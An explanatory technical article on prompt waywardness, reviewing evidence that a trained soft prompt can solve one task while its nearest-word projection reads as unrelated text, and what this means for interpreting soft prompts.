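# Prompt waywardness: why the words nearest to a soft prompt need not describe what it does

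## Soft prompts and how they are projected onto words

A soft prompt is a short sequence of trained vectors that engineers place ahead of a language model's input to make it perform a task. In prompt waywardness, a soft prompt works well for one task even though the words nearest to its vectors form text about an unrelated subject or instructions for a different task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues named the effect in *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) and tested it on GPT-2 models. Because of this effect, turning a soft prompt back into words may not show what it does. The geometry of that conversion partly explains the mismatch.

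### Embeddings and prompt tuning

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. With V tokens in the vocabulary and d numbers in each vector, the embeddings form a table E with V rows and d columns. After the lookup, the model does only arithmetic on vectors, and the same arithmetic works on a vector that matches no row of E.

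Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, built a training method on this fact. They took T5, a language model from Google, and froze it, meaning that they left all of its own weights unchanged. In front of the embedded input they put L extra vectors, and they trained only those. Training starts from an array of L × d numbers, either random or copied from the embeddings of real words. The model processes the array together with a training input, a loss function measures how far the output falls from the right answer, and backpropagation works out how a small change to each number in the array would alter the loss. The optimiser then adjusts the array, and the cycle repeats. In the notation of Khashabi and colleagues, the result is

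p* = argmin over p in ℝ^(L×d) of the average of loss(M(p + x), y),

where M is the frozen model, the pairs (x, y) are the training examples, and the plus sign means that the vectors of p go in front of those of x.

Soft prompts are attractive because they are small and let one frozen copy of a model serve any number of tasks. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers. With 100 vectors, prompt tuning matched full retraining of this model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks.

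No term in the loss depends on how close the vectors lie to any word. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) likewise notes that a trained soft prompt vector need not correspond to any token in natural language.

### Faithful descriptions and readable ones

People have still tried to read soft prompts. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) attributes the temptation to the fact that soft prompts and word embeddings share a space, so each vector of a soft prompt has natural neighbours among words, unlike the weights that other tuning methods add.

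There are also practical reasons to want a soft prompt in words. A soft prompt works only with the model that produced it, because other models have different embedding spaces, and it can't be used where a provider accepts only text. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, list portability and use through text-only interfaces among the advantages of ordinary text prompts. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, add that soft prompts often outperform hand-written ones, so people might learn from a readable soft prompt how to write better instructions or how the model represents a task.

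All of these hopes depend on a faithful description, one that reflects what the soft prompt makes the model do. A description can be readable without being faithful. For example, a method might render a soft prompt that sorts film reviews into positive and negative as "Translate the sentence into French". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two qualities, since an explanation that convinces people without being accurate may be the worst case. Their standard of faithfulness is stricter than the one used here, because it concerns the model's reasoning process as well as its behaviour. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so a single counterexample can rule out almost any method, and it is more useful to ask how far a description can be trusted.

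One way to measure this is the replacement test. The experimenter replaces the soft prompt with the description, used as a text prompt, and measures how much of the effect remains. Patel and colleagues call the difference in score the "performance differential" and list it beside two other measures: the difference between the model's outputs under the two prompts, and the distance from each vector to the nearest embedding. The distance measure is the weakest of the three because it assumes that neighbouring vectors have similar effects, which waywardness puts in doubt.

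The replacement test needs a baseline, the model's score with no prompt. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Patel and colleagues got 62% accuracy from a small T5 with a soft prompt and 38% with no prompt. A description that gave 38% accuracy would therefore be no improvement over no prompt, even though it retained about three fifths of the soft prompt's accuracy. Percentages of "performance retained", such as the 32% that Kongsomjit and colleagues report for descriptions from a trained translator model, mean little without this baseline.

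A poor result is also ambiguous, because the description may be wrong or the frozen model may be bad at following instructions. When Lester and colleagues gave T5 the hand-written prompts that others had used with GPT-3, it performed far below GPT-3 models of comparable size, though there is no reason to think those prompts misdescribed their tasks. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) similarly reports that generally accurate descriptions did not necessarily lead the model to output the class labels that the soft prompt had produced. A sensible control is to test a correct description written by a person. If the model also does poorly with that, the poor result cannot be attributed to the original description.

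### The two maps

Khashabi and colleagues define one map from text to vectors and another from vectors to text. The first is the ordinary lookup, which replaces each token with its row of E, so a text of L tokens gives exactly one L × d array of numbers. The second is the nearest-word projection. For the soft-prompt vector at each position, it returns the token whose row of E has the highest dot product with that vector, meaning the largest sum of the products of their matching entries. It handles each position separately, regardless of whether the tokens make a sentence together.

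Projection maps a continuum of vectors onto only V possible tokens at each position, so many vectors must share a token. This does not show that *every* token has many vectors that project to it, since one token could in principle take nearly the whole space. Khashabi and colleagues show that every token does in their Proposition 1, which concerns projections that choose the nearest embedding under a metric. A metric is a measure of distance that obeys the usual rules, including the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route).

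Let e be a token's embedding, and let R be the distance from e to the closest other embedding. Suppose a vector x lies less than R/2 from e. Every other embedding f is at least R from e, so by the triangle inequality f is more than R/2 from x. So e is the nearest embedding to x, and x projects onto e's token. The infinitely many vectors within R/2 of e therefore all project onto the same token.

The proposition is stated for any metric, which is slightly too general. Under the discrete metric, where any two distinct points are at distance 1, the ball contains only e. The argument holds for Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

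According to Proposition 2, which extends the claim from nearest-neighbour rules to projections in general, a projection drawn uniformly at random from all possible projections will, with probability 1, send infinitely many vectors to every token. The proof compares the cardinalities of sets, which do not by themselves determine probabilities, although the claim is true if each vector is assigned to a token independently and uniformly at random. But a projection drawn that way ignores distance, and the result does not guarantee anything about a particular projection that someone actually uses.

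### A token that never wins

The dot product is not a metric. Four tokens with embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.1, 0.1) and D = (−1, −1) illustrate the difference.

The vector (2, 1) has dot products of 2 with A, 1 with B, 0.3 with C and −3 with D, so it projects onto A. The vector (10, −5) is far from (2, 1) and points in a different direction, but it also projects onto A, with a dot product of 10 against 0.5 for C and −5 for B and D. C's scores are low throughout. Even C's own embedding has a dot product of only 0.02 with itself, less than the 0.1 it has with A and with B. The table also gives cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length. Lester and colleagues used this measure when they examined the neighbours of their soft prompts.

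| Vector | Highest dot product | Smallest Euclidean distance | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | A | A | C |
| (10, −5) | A | A | A |
| (0.3, 0.2) | A | C | C |
| (0.1, 0.1), the embedding of C | A and B tie | C | C |

Under Euclidean distance, C has a region of its own, as Proposition 1 guarantees, which includes every vector within about 0.45 of its embedding. It has no region under the dot product, because C lies inside the triangle ABD and is a weighted average of its corners, roughly 0.37 A + 0.37 B + 0.27 D. The dot product of any vector with C is therefore the same weighted average of its dot products with A, B and D, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. C ties for the largest only at the zero vector, where all four dot products are zero.

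This problem is well known in research on search by dot product. *Maximum Inner-Product Search using Tree Data-structures* (2012) points out that a vector need not be its own best match. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) describes the regions of vectors that share a best match as cones extending from the origin, some of which may be empty. If a token's cone is not empty, many vectors still map to that token, even though the dot product is not a metric. If the token has a strictly higher dot product with some vector than every other token does, it still will after any small enough change to the vector, or after the vector is multiplied by any positive number.

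The proposition covers only metrics, but the experiments use a projection defined by the highest dot product, which is not a metric. A footnote sets non-metric distances aside as one of a few "unnatural or degenerate" cases. The waywardness hypothesis covers *any* target text, meaning any text that an experimenter wants the soft prompt to project onto. Under the dot product, the hypothesis can hold only if every token in the vocabulary is reachable, because no soft prompt, whatever its task, could project onto a text containing an unreachable token.

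### How often real models have unreachable tokens

GPT-2 uses the same matrix E to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens. It finds the most likely next token by comparing dot products, just as the projection does, so a word that no vector can project onto is also one the model can never rank first. Earlier research on how models select output tokens is therefore useful for understanding the projection.

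Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved the general form of the triangle argument in *Stolen Probability*. A word can never receive the highest probability if its embedding lies inside the convex hull of the vocabulary, the smallest convex shape that encloses all the embeddings. They then looked for such words in six small language models with 50 to 200 dimensions and counted between 2,009 and 6,155 in each. Because an exact check was too slow, they used an approximate method and set its threshold at the lowest value that would flag at least 1,000 words, so the counts are a poor measure of how common the problem is. The fall in the counts as the number of dimensions rose is more informative.

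Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, gave an exact test for unreachable tokens, which no input vector can make score highest. A token is reachable if some vector satisfies one linear inequality for each other token, which linear programming can check. Because this is slow, they first ran a quick search that starts at the token's own embedding and, whenever another token scores highest, reflects the vector across the boundary between the two. They found no unreachable tokens in seven language models, and the quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, nearly all of them rare fragments or encoding artifacts. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformer language models and also found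 none.

The GPT-2 in that list of seven is the smallest of the family, but Khashabi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2 Large. The result probably carries over to the larger model. Grivas and colleagues found that with 10,000 randomly placed embeddings, unreachable tokens are no longer expected above about 30 dimensions, and GPT-2 Large has 1,280. Trained embeddings are not random, though, so only checking GPT-2 Large's own embedding matrix would settle the matter. That would take little computing time, since checking all 150 models took three days on one 12-core processor. Even if a few tokens were unreachable, the results for translation models suggest that they would be fragments no one would put in an instruction. The claim about "any text" would then have to be narrowed to any text one is likely to want.

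A text made of reachable tokens has a large region of soft prompts that project onto it. Khashabi and colleagues used task instructions averaging 14 tokens as targets. In GPT-2 Large, a soft prompt of that length has 14 vectors of 1,280 numbers each, or 17,920 adjustable values. The projection imposes one inequality for each rival token at each position. These inequalities limit the values but fix none of them, so all 17,920 can still vary at once. Whether some setting of them also solves a given task can't be determined from the geometry alone. It depends on how the frozen model responds to vectors between its embeddings. The model's own training never covered that part of the space, and Patel and colleagues expect its behaviour there to be "highly jagged and unruly".

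## The waywardness hypothesis and its experimental test

Khashabi and colleagues conjectured that, for any task and any target text, some soft prompt that projects onto the text solves the task almost as well as the best unconstrained soft prompt. They tested this by training soft prompts for one task while keeping them close to the embeddings of an unrelated text.

### The hypothesis

Their Hypothesis 1, in slightly simplified notation, is that for all lengths L, models M and datasets D, there is a small Δ such that for any target text of L tokens there is a soft prompt p̃ of L vectors with

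1. |ℓ(p̃; D_test) − ℓ(p*; D_test)| < Δ, and
2. proj(p̃) = the target text.

In condition 1, ℓ is the average loss on the dataset's test examples, and p* is the unconstrained prompt, a soft prompt of the same length trained only for the task. The loss of the wayward prompt p̃ must be within Δ of the loss of p*. Condition 2 requires every vector of p̃ to project onto the right token.

Δ may depend on the length, the model and the dataset, but a single Δ has to cover every target text of that length. The hypothesis therefore has to hold for the worst text, not just on average. The soft prompt is chosen after the text, so it can be different for each one.

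The hypothesis is nearly trivial unless Δ is small. There are only finitely many texts of L tokens, so if each of them has at least one soft prompt that projects onto it, some Δ will be large enough for all of them. Khashabi and colleagues set no threshold for "small", so the size of the gap has to be measured. The gap is relative to the best soft prompt, and if no soft prompt can make the model do a task, the best score is poor and easy to match. The hypothesis is therefore interesting only for tasks that soft prompts solve.

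### Training a wayward prompt

To find wayward prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary loss of prompt tuning:

ℓ′(p) = ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − E(t)‖² / L

Here E(t) is the array of embeddings of the target text t. The penalty is the squared Euclidean distance between the soft prompt and that array, divided by the number of vectors, and γ sets the penalty's weight. With γ = 0, training is ordinary prompt tuning. With a very large γ, the soft prompt stays very close to the target text's embeddings and does the task badly.

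The projection uses the dot product, so a vector can move far from its token's embedding and still project to that token. The penalty discourages such moves even though the hypothesis allows them. Failing to find a wayward prompt with this loss would therefore not prove that none exists.

The experiments score the projection by prompt F1, which combines the share of projected words that occur in the target text with the share of the target's words that occur in the projection. One wrong word in a 14-word text gives a score of about 93%. The score ignores punctuation and articles and reduces words to their base forms, so even 100% does not guarantee the exact match in condition 2. Prompt F1 changes only when a vector crosses into another token's region, so it gives the optimiser no direction to follow and can't serve as the penalty.

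Khashabi and colleagues started each soft prompt at the target text's own embeddings and trained it for 2,000 steps on batches of eight examples, with a learning rate of 0.01 and γ = 0.01. They repeated every run with three random seeds. They trained each unconstrained prompt from the same starting point and at the same length, with γ = 0.

Starting the soft prompt at the target text makes the comparison of accuracies fair, but it also makes a high prompt F1 easier to reach, because the prompt only has to stay near that text. Some of the overlap might remain even without the penalty, since *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports that in newer models the nearest word stays the same even when the vector changes a lot. The penalty does contribute, because prompt F1 rose as Khashabi and colleagues increased its weight, γ.

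### Results on five datasets

The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and 62 target texts. Of these, 32 were task instructions from the Natural-Instructions collection, chosen to be unrelated to the five test tasks. The other 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large text corpus, with about the same average length as the instructions and little or no overlap with descriptions of the test tasks. The table gives averages over all 62 texts and three seeds, with accuracy loss as a percentage of the unconstrained accuracy.

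| Dataset | Task | Unconstrained accuracy | Wayward accuracy | Relative loss | Prompt F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | Film reviews, five ratings | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | News, four topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
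| TREC | Questions, six types of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On four of the datasets, a soft prompt could keep nearly all of its accuracy while about 94 to 98% of its projection matched a text unrelated to the task. This is strong evidence against inferring a soft prompt's task from its nearest words. TREC is the exception, with a prompt F1 of 86%. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that effective soft prompts for TREC may be hard to learn.

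Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy fell by 2.2% when the target text was a task instruction, but by only 0.6% when it was a random sentence. Part of this difference may be due to the trade-off between accuracy and overlap, as prompt F1 was about two points higher for the instructions. But on AGNews the overlap was practically the same for both, and accuracy still fell by 1.6% with the instructions and not at all with the random sentences. A soft prompt close to an instruction for another task may have to overcome some of that instruction's effect. If so, the target text is not quite as arbitrary as the hypothesis implies.

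The hypothesis has to hold for every text, including the worst one, and the averages also can't show whether it does. Khashabi and colleagues do not report the largest loss among the 62 texts, or separate results for instructions that contradict the task, such as one to reverse a review's sentiment. They also measured accuracy, whereas condition 1 is about loss. Loss can rise without accuracy falling if a model still gives the right answers but becomes much less confident in them.

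They varied γ from 0 to 0.03 on SST-2 and AGNews, using the instructions as targets. As γ increased, accuracy fell and overlap rose. They report that prompt F1 can be near 100% with less than a 1% loss in accuracy. This fits SST-2, where γ = 0.01 already gave 99% overlap with a 0.7% loss, but it fits the AGNews average less well, with a 1.6% loss at 97% overlap.

### The words that escape

Khashabi and colleagues say that a prompt F1 of 94% or more usually means one wrong word, with almost no meaningful difference from the target. But their own examples suggest that the wrong word can matter a lot.

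One target text for SST-5 is a sentence that ends by denying that certain people are "passive sheep". In one soft prompt's projection, this phrase becomes "terrible sheep", and in another's it becomes "terrible GoPro". A second target for the same dataset is a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range. There, a vector that should have projected onto a comma projects onto "terrible", a word that is unusual in code but fits the soft prompt's task of rating films.

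For AGNews, one target is an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. In one projection, "Category" has replaced "and", and in another, the name of the footballer Messi appears near the beginning. Both are plausible traces of the task, which is to sort news into topics, including sport.

Khashabi and colleagues followed the set-up of *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021), in which the model classifies text by completing a short phrase such as "This is …" with a word that stands for a class. This may explain "terrible", since a vector close to a possible answer word could help by making the model more likely to use words of that kind.

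On SST-5, the soft prompts whose projections contained "terrible" were more accurate than those that projected exactly onto the target text. For the sheep sentence, the soft prompt with the exact projection scored 51.2%, and the one with "terrible sheep" scored 53.6%. For the line of code, the soft prompt with the exact projection scored 50.5%, and the two with "terrible" scored 52.0% and 53.3%. In the AGNews example, however, the soft prompt with the exact projection had the highest accuracy, 89.2%.

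These are a few selected examples, and some of the mismatched words, such as "GoPro" or a full stop, have no obvious link to the task. A proper test would collect the mismatched words from all the runs and see whether people could guess the dataset from them. If they could, someone inspecting an imperfect wayward prompt would learn more from those words than from the text as a whole. The exact projections among the examples offer no such clue, and they show that condition 2 can be met at a reasonable accuracy, at least if punctuation and articles are ignored.

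### Text length and model size

The hypothesis covers target texts of any length, but the effect is weaker for very short ones. Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts for AGNews with target texts of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens. With four tokens, prompt F1 was below 60%, equivalent to missing more than one and a half of every four words. With 14 or more tokens, F1 was close to 100% and the prompts lost little accuracy.

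A weak penalty can't account for the result at four tokens. The penalty is divided by L, so moving a single vector adds 3.5 times as much to it in a soft prompt of four vectors as in one of 14. Khashabi and colleagues think that so short a soft prompt has too little expressive power, meaning that it can produce too small a range of behaviours in the model. With only four vectors, each one has to contribute more to solving the task, so it is harder to keep it where it is.

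They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on SST-2, using the 30 random sentences and choosing γ so that prompt F1 stayed above 98%. The relative accuracy loss was 1.2% in the smallest model (124 million weights), 0.5 to 0.7% in the two middle ones and 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion). Larger models therefore appear more wayward, but the comparison used one dataset and the losses differ by at most about one percentage point.

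### Target texts that describe the task

As a control, Khashabi and colleagues wrote five correct descriptions of each task and used those as target texts. The average relative loss of accuracy was 1.6% for correct descriptions and 1.4% for irrelevant texts. One might expect a smaller loss for correct descriptions if the words near a soft prompt had anything to do with its effect. They conclude from these results that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved".

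| Dataset | Loss, correct description | Loss, irrelevant text | Prompt F1, correct description | Prompt F1, irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | 0.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | 1.4% | 0.8% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Subj | 4.1% | 1.5% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| TREC | 0.5% | 2.3% | 99.3% | 86.1% |

The control supports a narrower conclusion, that a soft prompt does not need to be near a correct description to work. It is a poor test of whether such a description helps. The irrelevant texts caused so little loss that correct descriptions had hardly any room to do better, and the near-equal averages depend on Subj. Without Subj, the loss is about 1.0% for correct descriptions and 1.4% for irrelevant texts.

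The result for TREC is the opposite of the average. With correct descriptions, the same training procedure gave 99% overlap and lost 0.5% of accuracy, compared with 86% and 2.3% for irrelevant texts. So TREC's poor result in the main experiment can't be due only to the difficulty of learning soft prompts for it. At least on this dataset, the task seems easier to solve with a soft prompt near a text that describes it.

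Measuring the loss relative to the unconstrained prompt can also hide a benefit. On AGNews, the unconstrained prompts reached 91.8% in the control and 88.1% in the main experiment, although neither set had a penalty and they differed only in starting text and length. This gap is larger than most of the effects under study. The control prompts may have done better because they started from a correct description, or because they were longer, since accuracy on AGNews rises with length. Whatever the cause, it raised the scores of both the unconstrained and the constrained prompts, so the relative loss doesn't show it.

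### Why wayward prompts are possible

Khashabi and colleagues explain waywardness by arguing that many soft prompts project to the same text and that deep networks give their inputs great expressive power. Because soft prompts enter before the first layer, those that project to the same text can produce many different behaviours, "no matter how narrow" the regions around the individual tokens are.

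That can't be literally true. A language model's output probabilities change continuously with its input vectors, so a soft prompt close enough to a text's embeddings has nearly the same effect as the text. A narrow enough region would therefore contain no wayward prompts. The explanation depends on how far a soft prompt has to move before the model's behaviour changes, compared with how far it can move before its nearest words change. Khashabi and colleagues report accuracy and prompt F1 but not these distances, so their explanation remains an intuition.

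Their evidence for the role of depth is the comparison of model sizes. But larger GPT-2 models are wider as well as deeper. From the smallest to the largest, the number of layers rises from 12 to 48 and the length of each embedding from 768 to 1,600 numbers. A soft prompt of 14 vectors therefore has 10,752 adjustable values in the smallest model and 22,400 in the largest. The additional values could reduce the accuracy loss by themselves, much as adding vectors does. Separating the effects of depth and width would require models that differ only in depth.

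Theoretical work gives a more mixed picture of how much a soft prompt can do. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed the attention layer, the part of the model that moves information between positions. For each position it computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the positions it can draw on, with weights that sum to 1. A soft-prompt vector s takes a share a of the weight and leaves the rest divided among the input words in the same proportions as before. If the output without s is t, the output with it is

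t′ = a · Ws + (1 − a) · t,

where W is a fixed matrix of the model. Within that layer, the soft prompt can push the output towards Ws, but it can't make the model attend more to one input word relative to another. The push can change attention in later layers, though less freely than retraining the weights can.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small transformers. They used prefix-tuning, which trains extra vectors at every layer and can do anything a soft prompt can. They trained one model to sort digits in ascending order. Retraining its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning got 0%. When a model had originally been trained on a mix of four tasks, a prefix could make it do any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached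 only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill.

This suggests a different explanation of waywardness. GPT-2 has probably learned to recognise sentiment and topic from its training text, so a soft prompt only has to select an ability the model already has. A small effect in the right direction may be enough, and many soft prompts could produce it, including some close to the embeddings of almost any text. Petrov and colleagues caution that they mostly studied toy problems. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes significantly change the attention patterns of large language models. This is compatible with the formula, because a prefix takes attention weight away from the input and affects later layers.

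Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, given the right prefix. This seems to suggest that prefixes have unlimited expressive power, but they chose the weights by hand and consider them unlikely to arise in ordinary training. The prefix can also be very long. In the lowest dimension the theorem covers, the bound on its length grows as the 378th power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, although the bound may not be tight.

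Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that one attention layer with random rather than hand-picked weights can approximate a broad class of functions, though this requires a longer soft prompt, larger soft-prompt vectors and a wider model. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* also proves universality for a single layer, and gives an exponential lower bound on the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorise a dataset.

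None of these theorems explains the experiments. They allow soft prompts of any length and place the vectors anywhere the proof requires, while a wayward prompt has about 14 vectors that must stay near given embeddings. They also obtain universality with a single layer, so it does not require depth. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that soft prompts improved a network trained to predict flips of coins with random biases, but could not adapt it optimally to a mixture of two coins.

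### Newer models

Khashabi and colleagues expected their findings to apply beyond GPT-2, but nobody appears to have repeated the constrained experiment on a newer text-only language model. The "all M" in the hypothesis is therefore an extrapolation for those models. In 2026, Kongsomjit and colleagues still cited the original result as the reason not to trust nearest words.

The most closely related result comes from models that combine text and images. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts in three such models, which generate images, detect objects and classify pictures. Changes within a small fixed distance of any prompt could make the models generate or recognise an arbitrary subject. These changes worked only for the model and the starting point that had produced them. Although the setting is different, Trabucco also found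 that almost any starting text has a solution nearby.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) raises a related problem for ordinary text. It describes a search for instructions that improve a language model's performance on a task while avoiding all vocabulary and strategies relevant to that task. So even when the words of a prompt are known exactly, they may not describe its effect.

It is hard to predict how a current model would do in the constrained experiment. The trend within the GPT-2 family suggests that a larger model would lose less accuracy when its soft prompt is kept close to a chosen text. But GPT-2 was not specially trained to follow instructions. A model that was might respond more strongly to vectors near the embeddings of an instruction, and so lose more accuracy. The original experiment was small enough to repeat. Khashabi and colleagues put its main part at 93 hours on a single A100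 graphics processor.

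## What the nearest words say about ordinarily trained soft prompts

The GPT-2 experiments show that a soft prompt's nearest words can be unrelated to its task, so those words alone aren't a reliable guide to what the prompt does. The experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such prompts, because Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for them. Whether the nearest words are usually uninformative depends on how ordinary training moves the prompt's vectors.

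### From existence to unfaithfulness

The argument against relying on the projection has two premises:

1. For almost any text, and any task that soft prompts can solve, some soft prompt solves the task and projects onto the text.
2. A faithful reading varies with what a soft prompt does, so it gives different descriptions to soft prompts that make the model do different things.

Suppose one soft prompt sorts film reviews, another sorts news, and both project onto the same sentence. That sentence misdescribes at least one of them, so the projection alone can't establish what a soft prompt does.

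Khashabi and colleagues came close to producing such sets. They used the same texts for all five datasets, so each text had soft prompts for five different tasks that projected onto it exactly or almost exactly. The few mismatched words sometimes hinted at the task, but a closer match to the chosen text would remove those hints.

It does not follow that the projection of an ordinarily trained soft prompt is uninformative. Forged signatures exist, but a signature is usually good evidence because few people forge them. A projection t favours task A over task B to the extent that the ratio

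P(t | A) / P(t | B)

is greater than 1. Here P(t | A) is the probability that a soft prompt trained for A ends up projecting onto t. Someone who searches for wayward prompts picks t without regard to the task, which brings the ratio close to 1. In ordinary training, the ratio depends on where the nearest words come from.

### Starting words that survive training

Khashabi and colleagues remark that ordinarily trained soft prompts project onto "seemingly irrelevant" tokens, but they give no count. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* gives one for six models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Each soft prompt had 256 vectors and was trained to make a model imitate a version of itself that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had made better at mathematics or programming. The vectors started as copies of randomly sampled token embeddings.

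After training, 84 to 100% of the vectors in each model still had their starting token as the nearest word. But in five of the six models, the vectors had moved a long way from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it of only 0.25 to 0.34 (an angle of 70 to 76 degrees).

A token can remain the nearest at such an angle because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with 8 billion weights, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. The best match for a vector among 150,000 random directions would reach only about 0.08. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.25 to its starting token will therefore stay closer to it than to any other, unless training pushes it towards another token in particular. These figures are rough, since real embeddings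 are not random directions, but they suggest that training moved the vectors mostly in directions that correspond to no single word.

For these soft prompts, the ratio must be close to 1. The starting tokens were unrelated to the task, and nearly all of them were still the nearest words after training, even though no penalty kept the vectors close to them. Training did change the nearest words of the remaining vectors, at most 16%, so those words could be more informative, but the study gives only the percentages.

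The sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS, is the exception. Its vectors hardly changed direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.999. The study also examined this model's behaviour most closely, measuring how far the soft prompt moved the model's next-token probabilities towards those of the improved version. The starting vectors closed 2% of the gap, and the trained vectors closed 86.8%. The projection barely changed between the two, so it can't explain the difference. This violated the second premise within a single training run, although nobody was trying to violate it.

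### Task words among the neighbours

The main evidence that the nearest words do describe what a soft prompt does comes from older work by Lester and colleagues. They listed the five nearest words to each vector of their T5 soft prompts and found tight clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally". This shows that the vectors lay near words, but it doesn't connect those words to the task. A vector that started at a word and stayed near it would also have a cluster of related neighbours.

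When Lester and colleagues started the vectors at the embeddings of the class labels, the words that the model has to output as answers, the labels typically remained the nearest words. In that case, the nearest words reveal something about the task only because the engineers put it there. Lester and colleagues also found labels among the nearest words to soft prompts that had started from random numbers or common words. Those labels probably came from training.

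For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Lester and colleagues noticed many neighbours such as "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science. These neighbours may reflect the task, but taking the five nearest words to each vector in a 100-vector soft prompt gives a list of 500, and someone who knows the task will probably find a few that fit. A stricter test would ask people who do not know the dataset to identify it from the list. Labels are also a limited clue, because a soft prompt surrounded by "true" and "false" might answer questions about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Apart from the labels, Lester and colleagues did not find their soft prompts interpretable.

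### Replacing vectors with their nearest words

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) applied the replacement test to the projection. It trained soft prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text, to find objects in specialised pictures such as aerial photographs. Each soft prompt had one to three vectors, placed between the image and the question, and every vector started as the embedding of a space character. After training, the study replaced each vector with its nearest text token and measured detection accuracy again, on a scale from 0 to 100.

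| Dataset | No soft prompt | Soft prompt | Nearest text tokens | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport from the air | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 36% |
| Document elements | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 13% |
| Industrial defects | 4.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 29% |
| Thermal camera | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 27% |
| Lacrosse | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 35% |
| Defects in wood | 5.9 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 55% |
| Sports actions | 2.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | none |
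| wb-prova (plants and animals) | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 | none |

The nearest tokens did better than no soft prompt on six of the eight datasets, and together they kept about 33% of the soft prompts' gain on those six. Over all eight, they kept about 24%. The main text nevertheless describes the replacement as keeping "most of the adaptation", which fits only the raw scores. Averaged over these eight datasets and a ninth on which nothing worked, the nearest tokens scored 9.9 and the soft prompts 13.1, but the model scored 8.9 without either. The study also treats differences below about one point as ties, because results vary a lot between training runs. By that rule, the nearest tokens clearly helped on only four datasets.

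Even this partial success may have little to do with what the vectors learned. According to the same study, the token nearest to a vector is usually the space character it was initialized from, so replacing the vectors with their nearest tokens would mostly undo the training. The study assumes that adding a space doesn't change the input's meaning, yet the replacement moved the score by up to 3.4 points from the baseline. Either some of the nearest tokens were not plain spaces, or extra spaces affect detection. Testing the untrained spaces in the same position would show how much of the retained gain comes from training.

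The result was clearer in a smaller experiment in the study, which trained soft prompts of ten vectors to make a 2-billion-weight model add or multiply numbers without any written instruction. The four soft prompts, one for each operation with one-digit and with two-digit numbers, produced the exact answer to 86 to 100% of new problems. At all 40 positions, the nearest word was the same rare musical symbol, with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 to 0.82. The soft prompts for addition and multiplication therefore have identical projections, although again nobody had searched for this. The similarities are so uniform that the vectors may never have moved far from a shared starting region. The study describes the training as light but does not report where the vectors started.

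### A vector near "French" and one near nothing

The most readable neighbours come from Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*. They trained a separate vector for each instruction, such as answering in French or using 50 to 70 words. Training brings the model's output with the vector closer to its output with the written instruction. In two models with 8 billion weights, the word nearest to the "French" vector was "French", with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. The vectors for word counts were nearest to numbers such as "50" and "70".

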